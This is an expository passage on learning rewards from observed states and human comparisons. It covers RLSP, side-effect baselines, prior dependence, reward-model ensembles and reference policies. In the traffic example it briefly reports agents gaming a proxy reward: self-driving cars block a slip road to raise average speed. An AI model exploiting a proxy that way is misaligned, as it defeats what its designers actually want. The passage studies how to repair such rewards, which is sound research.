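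If RLSP were just a complicated way to preserve the observed state, a simpler rule should work equally well. In the Deep RLSP paper, Lindner and colleagues tested a rule that weights each feature in proportion to its value in s₀, so the robot earns more reward in states that resemble s₀. The rule ignores how s₀ came about.

On the five grids, Deep RLSP behaved like the original method, but the simple rule often failed. It didn't protect the toy train. In the battery grid, it made the robot save the remaining battery. The robot collected apples but avoided the farthest tree, because the rule also rewarded it for staying where it had started. The robot also broke the vase, because the feature counted broken vases and there were none in s₀, so the weight was zero. Lindner and colleagues think that counting intact vases would probably have fixed this.

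The failures with the train, apples and batteries are strong evidence against calling RLSP a starting-state baseline. RLSP uses the starting state to infer what Alice was trying to do, and the robot may then move away from that state. A penalty on change lacks this flexibility. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest that a robot with such a penalty might buy coffee instead of making it, to avoid affecting the water and the coffee maker.

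In larger environments, the simple rule did surprisingly well. Lindner and colleagues used simulated bodies with many joints and trained an expert on the true reward for each task. The other methods were given between 1 and 50 states from the expert's behaviour and had to reproduce that behaviour. From a single state of a cheetah-like figure running backwards, the simple rule scored 12,443 and Deep RLSP scored 5,730, compared with 13,361 for the expert. But on a pole-balancing task, Deep RLSP averaged 303 out of 1,000 from one state and the simple rule only 6, though Deep RLSP's results varied greatly across three runs.

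A state in these environments includes speeds as well as positions, so a robot that stays close to a running state will keep running. The simple rule of treating the observed state as a target failed on more complicated skills, such as moving forward while balancing on one front leg. Deep RLSP learned that skill fairly well from a single state. The simple rule can therefore be enough when the task is to keep something going, but not when the task requires inferring how the state came about.

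None of these larger tests involved side effects, so the evidence that RLSP can prevent them still comes from small grids. Deep RLSP also looked back at most ten steps, because errors in its backward simulations accumulated over longer periods. In the vase example, ten steps would raise the probability that Alice cares from 0.5 to only 0.63.

Work on Deep RLSP suggests that a learning algorithm could easily learn a reward that favors the status quo. If the robot could learn any reward function, it might give a reward of 1 to the exact state it observed and 0 to everything else. Lindner and colleagues avoid this by having the robot first learn a set of features and then making the reward linear in them. They also warn that, without information about the earlier state, the algorithm could infer that the environment was always in its observed state and that the human did nothing. This didn't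 happen in their experiments, but a single observed state can't rule it out. The robot needs a source other than that state for both its features and its knowledge of the past.

Showing the robot how people behaved gives it more information. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a language model receives examples of a user's earlier behaviour, the current surroundings and the task, then chooses the relevant preference from a list. The examples make the model less dependent on a single state, but somebody has to decide which preferences go on the list.

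### Breathable air and stuck windows

Explicit baselines and RLSP both assume that the world is partly the way it is because that suits people. Turner and colleagues observe that the usual baselines make different assumptions about how this came about, and that stepwise inaction allows for people responding to the agent. RLSP assumes that one noisily rational person, Alice, has spent T steps improving whatever she could. This assumption is more specific, so when it is true the robot can learn more, such as which changes Alice would like to see continue.

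Shah and colleagues acknowledge that RLSP would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because the oxygen would be there whether people wanted it or not. Its presence is equally likely under every reward function, so the robot's belief about its value stays at the prior. If the prior mean is zero, a risk-neutral robot would use up the oxygen for a small gain. A penalty measured from the starting state or from inaction would discourage this, because it applies regardless of how the oxygen got there. Shah and colleagues consider RLSP's limitation a minor problem for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems.

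People have added carbon dioxide to the air by burning fuel. A robot could mistake this by-product for something they wanted, much as the robot in the battery grid inferred that Alice disliked spare batteries. To avoid the mistake, it would have to know that people burned the fuel for heat and transport.

The opposite problem arises when people dislike a state but can't change it. Suppose Alice wants the window closed, but the frame has swollen and she can't move it. If the robot knows this, all three hypotheses predict an open window and the average weight stays at 0. If the robot mistakenly thinks she could have closed the window, the average rises to about +5, and the robot has a reason to leave the window open.

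Freedman and colleagues define the options behind an observed state as all the states the person could have reached in the time available. Here the robot wrongly assumes that Alice could have closed the window. A starting-state penalty would discourage closing the window whether or not the robot knows what Alice can do, so RLSP does better here if the robot knows. If it doesn't, RLSP also wrongly discourages closing the window, and the robot believes that Alice wants it left open.

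Other people can also limit what someone can change. Lindner and colleagues point out that their model assumes only one person shapes the environment, while in real environments many people do so at once. If one housemate wants the heating at 17 degrees and the other at 21, they may settle on 19. A robot that attributes the setting to a single person would wrongly infer that this person likes 19 degrees.

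People who could change something may leave it as it is because they have more important things to do. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that accounts for how busy he is needn't conclude that he likes the mess. But the mess shows only that Bob valued tidying less than whatever he did instead, not how much he would like a robot to do it for him. People often want household robots for jobs like this, which they are too busy to do themselves.

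## Whether more evidence removes the reference point

If a robot can't tell from a messy room whether Bob would like it tidied, it can ask him. This ability to learn more is the best answer to the claim that the reference point has only moved from the starting state to the prior. A penalty measured from the starting state stays the same however much the robot learns, but a prior loses influence as evidence comes in. If the evidence eventually settles everything relevant to the robot's choices, its initial prior shouldn't matter.

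### How a prior fades

Suppose the robot's prior on the weight of broken vases is a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1. Each observation of Alice gives the robot a reading of the true weight, with a random error of variance 1. After n observations that average x, the posterior has

mean = (m + nx)/(n + 1) and variance = 1/(n + 1)

After nine observations, the variance is 0.1 and the prior mean counts for only a tenth of the estimate. If one designer chooses a prior mean of −3 and another +3, the first robot begins by protecting vases and the second by going out of its way to break them. If the nine observations average −4, the robots' estimates become −3.9 and −3.3, and both take the two-step detour.

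The reference point of a cautious planner also has less effect as evidence accumulates. Suppose the planner subtracts the variance of a plan's reward from its mean, and a plan breaks two more vases than the reference does. The plan initially loses 4 points for this uncertainty, but only 0.4 after nine observations. The reference is still in the formula, but it now has little effect on what the planner does.

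None of this happens for a feature that never varies. If no map contains lava, the variance of its weight is still 1 after nine thousand observations, and the cautious planner still subtracts 4 points for two squares of lava. If two robots' prior means for lava differ by 6, their posterior means will also differ by 6. The reply therefore holds for vases but not for lava, unless someone finds a way to give the robot evidence about lava.

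### Asking the designer

Mindermann and colleagues get more evidence by asking the designer a series of queries. In each one, she chooses the best from a small set of reward functions. The program picks the set for which it expects her answer to be most informative, and updates its posterior after each choice. In their flight example, the program couldn't tell from the designer's finished reward that she dislikes overnight flights. It can find out by asking her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers, one of which leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't want to book either flight, but the program can learn from her choice of the second that she dislikes flying overnight.

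Asking a designer to compare reward functions in pairs extracts more information than asking for her favourite, because her answers also cover the options that aren't the best. A perfectly reliable designer who picks her favourite of three reward functions gives one of three possible answers. If she compares all three in pairs, she reveals which of six possible rankings she holds.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with a simulated designer on a flight-shopping task and on a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. The agent started with a uniform prior over the candidate reward functions and planned with the posterior mean. After as few as five queries, asking the designer to choose from small random sets led to better behaviour in new environments than repeatedly asking for a choice from all 10,000 candidates. Selecting the sets to be informative improved the results further.

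In another of their experiments, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but one version of the agent assumed that the reward was linear. That agent became confident and still did badly in new environments, because no answer could add a hypothesis that its prior excluded.

These queries also can't help with lava if the training map has none. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest designing environments as well as queries. Liampas tried something similar by collecting batches of environments that the agent meets in use and asking the same query separately in each one. With queries about a single environment, the agent came close to the best performance after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward. With batches, it did so after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the number of environments and queries.

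In a further experiment, each new batch contained features absent from all earlier batches. The agent needed about 40 answers to reach the best performance. While the agent was still very unsure, the risk-averse planner's plans had almost half the variance of the risk-neutral planner's. In the main experiments, the cautious planner lost a lot of reward early on, but this loss fell abruptly at about the time the risk-neutral planner also became optimal. We should expect this if the reference point matters only while the agent is unsure.

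The conditions were favourable, though, because the designer was simulated and the agent had a weight for each feature before the feature appeared. The answers also had to be specific. When Liampas asked for one answer for a whole batch, the posterior never converged on a single reward function.

Even with a good system of queries, the robot has to do something when it first meets lava, and at that moment it has only its prior and its planning rule. The same is true for each unfamiliar thing, so a robot that keeps meeting new things will always rely on a reference point for some of them.

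### What comparisons leave open

Some things stay unknown even when every feature varies. Developers of chatbots usually learn what people want from comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and a reward model, which is a neural network that scores responses, learns to predict the choice. In the Bradley–Terry model, which is the usual model of human choice with only two options, the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is

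1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two responses have rewards of 3 and 1, people prefer the first about 88% of the time, and the same is true if the rewards are 103 and 101. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the true reward up to an additive constant, which more comparisons will never reveal.

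However many comparisons the agent sees, its beliefs about the constant therefore still come from the prior. Suppose the agent starts with independent priors of variance 1 on the rewards of two responses. Unlimited comparisons reduce the variance of the difference between the rewards to zero, but the variance of each reward falls only to 0.5. With a hundred responses it would fall to 0.01, but only because independent priors centred on zero imply that the average of a hundred rewards is close to zero.

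For a risk-neutral agent this is harmless, as long as adding a constant to the reward can't change how long the agent collects it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves more generally that all the reward functions that explain the same behaviour give the same difference in value between any two policies. The exact reward matters only for other questions, such as how a policy would do if the environment or the discount factor changed.

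Once a cautious agent knows all the reward differences, the constant becomes harmless to it too. If the remaining hypotheses differ only by constants, the worst one lowers the value of every plan by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. Evidence can therefore make the constant irrelevant without revealing it. The constant causes trouble earlier, while the hypotheses disagree about both it and the differences, because a planner can then mistake one kind of disagreement for the other.

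### How much of the disagreement is about the constant

Researchers often approximate a reward posterior with an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately on the same data. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten such models and measured how much they disagreed on four sets of test questions. Scores ran from 1 to 20. The table gives the average variance across the ten models, first for the score of the better response and then for its lead over the worse one:

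| Test questions | Variance of the score | Variance of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

On reasoning questions, the models' scores for a response differ widely, but the gap between its score and the alternative's is nearly the same across models. If we assume that each model adds its own constant to both scores, plus independent errors of equal size, the constants account for about 99% of the variance in the score on reasoning and 72% on chat. A planner that penalized this variance would mostly be penalizing disagreement that is irrelevant to choosing a response.

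Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues had already pointed out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that taking the minimum or median of several reward models' scores is "meaningless" if each model's scores are shifted by a different constant for each prompt. Their remedy adds a small penalty during training on the squared sum of the two responses' rewards. Rewards of 103 and 101 then become 1 and −1, which predict the same choices. This makes the models' scores comparable, but their common zero is the average reward of the two responses someone happened to compare.

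Eisenstein and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise for models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. These labels are meaningful without a comparison, so they can set the reward's absolute level, which comparisons leave undetermined.

Their experiments also show why a large dataset may not be enough to determine differences in reward. For each task, they trained 25 reward models that had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Training a language model to score well on one reward model increased the disagreement. The comparisons had determined the reward for the kinds of responses people had seen, and training moved the language model towards kinds they hadn't. Ensembles reduced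 the resulting errors but couldn't remove the ones that all the models shared.

### Fixed reference policies and data averages

Recent work on learning from preferences often fixes the constant in the reward by choosing something to compare with. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed reference policy, such as an approved policy or a pretrained model. In each round, the agent and the reference policy both attempt the task, and several sources give their preferences between the two attempts. Any constant in the reward cancels when the attempts are compared. The agent aims to maximize the probability that an ideal judge would prefer its attempt to the reference policy's.

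This removes the unknown constant, but the choice of reference can still affect which policy is best. Suppose one policy always earns 2, and another earns 0 or 5 with equal probability. If the reference policy always earns 0, the judge prefers the first policy's attempt to the reference's 88% of the time and the second's 75% of the time, so the first policy is better by this measure. If the reference always earns 5, the figures are 5% and 25%, so the second, riskier policy is better. More comparisons would help the agent estimate these probabilities, but the probabilities would still depend on the reference.

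Shi and colleagues also prove that more evidence can help only so much when the sources are biased. Averaging over more sources reduces random noise, but no algorithm can avoid a loss that grows with the total amount by which the sources' preferences depart from the ideal judge's. If they depart by 1% in every round, that total grows without limit.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) takes the zero point from the data instead. Its method trains several language models on separate parts of a set of comparisons. Each model implies a reward for every response, based on how much more likely the response is under that model than under the original model. The method then gives each response the lowest of these rewards.

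Before taking the worst case, it subtracts from each model's rewards that model's average reward for other responses to the same prompt in the data. This fits the assumption that the true reward averages zero under the data policy, the process that produced the responses. Barla and colleagues make this assumption "without loss of generality", and they are right about the true reward, because subtracting a constant doesn't change which response is best. But when the planner is unsure of the reward and plans for the worst case, its choice depends on the mix of responses in the data. In the earlier example with plans a and b, it would choose a if more than three quarters of the responses in the data were a, and b if fewer were.

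The data average is still a sensible reference for the guarantee Barla and colleagues want. They prove that, with high probability, their method doesn't overestimate how much better a response is than an average one from the data. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the result beat the original model 76% of the time, compared with about 70% for two other cautious methods.

### A variance penalty with free constants

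Language-model training usually has another reference policy as well. The developer subtracts β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, use the same β to decide how cautious the model should be about an uncertain reward. They replace the reward r of each response with

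−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the reward posterior. When β is very large, this is the ordinary average, and when β is close to zero, it is the worst case. If the posterior is normal, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. A model that has to stay close to its starting point therefore pays little for uncertainty, and one that may move far away pays a lot. Hahami and colleagues say that the two kinds of caution needn't share a coefficient and that they tie them together for simplicity.

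A shift that is the same for every hypothesis leaves the variance alone, but a different shift for each one doesn't. Take two reward models that both prefer response A to response B, and let β be 0.5, so the penalty equals the variance. (The variance here is the sample variance, which Hahami and colleagues use for ensembles.)

| | Scores for A | Scores for B | A after the penalty | B after the penalty |
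|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 added to the second model's scores | 4 and 4 | 0 and 3 | 4 | −3 |

With the original scores, the penalty favours B, although neither model does. After the shift, the penalty favours A, although the two models predict the same choices as before.

If c is the constant that each model adds, the variance of r + c is Var(r) + Var(c) + 2Cov(r, c). Var(c) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but the covariance can differ between responses. If the constants are unrelated to the models' other disagreements, the covariance will be zero on average, but it can be large by chance in a small ensemble. With ten models and the variances estimated above for reasoning questions, the covariance term would typically be about 0.3 in size, while the variance that the penalty is supposed to measure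 is under 0.05.

Hahami and colleagues don't fix these constants. When deriving an optimistic version of the formula, they shift the reward so that its highest possible value is zero, but the shift is the same for every hypothesis. They also recommend training reward models to report their confidence more accurately. That could improve the predicted preferences, but these depend only on differences between rewards, so the constants would remain free. Anyone using the formula with an ensemble would need another step to align the models, such as the one from Eisenstein and colleagues or the one from Barla and colleagues.

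Banerjee and colleagues avoid the problem in their theory but may still face it in their experiments. They define risk as the probability that training makes the policy no better than the reference policy, and they show how to minimize it using the full covariance of the rewards. A constant shared by all responses to a prompt then cancels, because making one response more likely makes others less likely. Their experiments use the variance of each response's score but not the covariances. If the scores still contain constants with a variance of 4, responses with variances of 0.1 and 1 will appear to have variances of 4.1 and 5, and the method will barely distinguish the reliable score from the unreliable one.

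The method still worked well. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the trained policy did worse than the reference policy 5–7% of the time, compared with 28–64% for ordinary training. Subtracting a tenth of the variance from the reward, a more common form of caution, did little better than ordinary training.

### When a random reference policy is good enough

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, found, however, that learning from comparisons with a reference policy does not always require a good one. Their method starts with a proxy reward and trains an agent on it. A simulated person then compares the agent's behaviour with a reference policy's, the method learns a correction to add to the proxy, and the cycle repeats.

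They tested it on lockdown rules for a pandemic, insulin doses, motorway traffic and a small grid in which an agent waters tomatoes. In the traffic task, the proxy rewarded a high average speed, so self-driving cars blocked the slip road to keep other vehicles from joining. The reference policies were realistic ones, such as imitations of a few human drivers. When the researchers replaced them with randomly initialized policies, performance was largely unchanged. They conclude that the results depend on which situations the reference policy covers, compared with the agent's own behaviour, and not on how well the reference policy performs.

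This result rules out one kind of dependence on the reference policy. The policy supplies examples for comparison, and a bad example can reveal that the proxy overvalues something just as well as a good one. It therefore doesn't have to stand in for what people want, as the baseline in a side-effect penalty does. But the result doesn't extend to planners that measure losses from the reference. The agent here maximizes the corrected reward, so the reference policy affects what it learns but never serves as its zero point. One of the paper's guarantees, proved under strong assumptions, is that once the agent's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. That guarantee would be nearly worthless if the reference policy were random.

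The method still depends on its starting point. At first it discourages corrections wherever the proxy agrees with people's choices, but it does this less as more comparisons arrive, so the designer has built in a prior whose influence fades. In the grid, a proxy that wrongly penalized some of the tomatoes delayed success but didn't prevent it. With a random neural network as the proxy, the method failed to reach near-optimal performance.

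### Tests for a hidden reference point

Anyone who can run an agent can look for its reference points without knowing the true reward, by changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes.

| What to change | What to keep the same | What a change in behaviour reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the features, or add a different constant to each reward hypothesis | The posterior and the length of episodes | The planning rule has a zero point |
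| Swap the prior on one feature | The evidence | The evidence hasn't settled that feature |
| Add one unavoidable square of lava to every training route | The proxy reward | The training environment is a baseline |
| Have the robot find a window stuck open instead of stuck closed | Its knowledge that nobody could have moved the window | The initial state is a baseline |
| Add a plan that the agent wouldn't choose | All the other plans | The agent judges plans by what else is available |
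| List ten nearly identical detours that Alice could have taken | Her actual behaviour | The agent's beliefs depend on how it counts her options |

A robot should change its behaviour when its training environment or the initial state gives it new information. The lava and window changes in the table give it none, so a robot that treats its surroundings only as evidence will behave as before. A robot that starts seeking out lava, or guards the window's initial position whichever that is, is using its surroundings as a baseline.

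It helps to swap the prior both before and after the agent has learned from people. If the gap between the resulting estimates doesn't shrink, as with lava, the designer's assumptions about that feature still determine what the robot does, and asking about the feature is likely to be more useful than collecting more of the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument limits this approach, since no amount of behaviour can show whether Alice avoids vases because she likes them or because she always picks her worst option.

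An agent can also pass a test because the shift was too small. In the example with plans a and b, adding 1 to every value under the second hypothesis does not change the worst-case planner's choice, but adding more than 2 reverses it. The tests are therefore most informative when they use a range of shifts and choices between plans that the agent rates almost equally.
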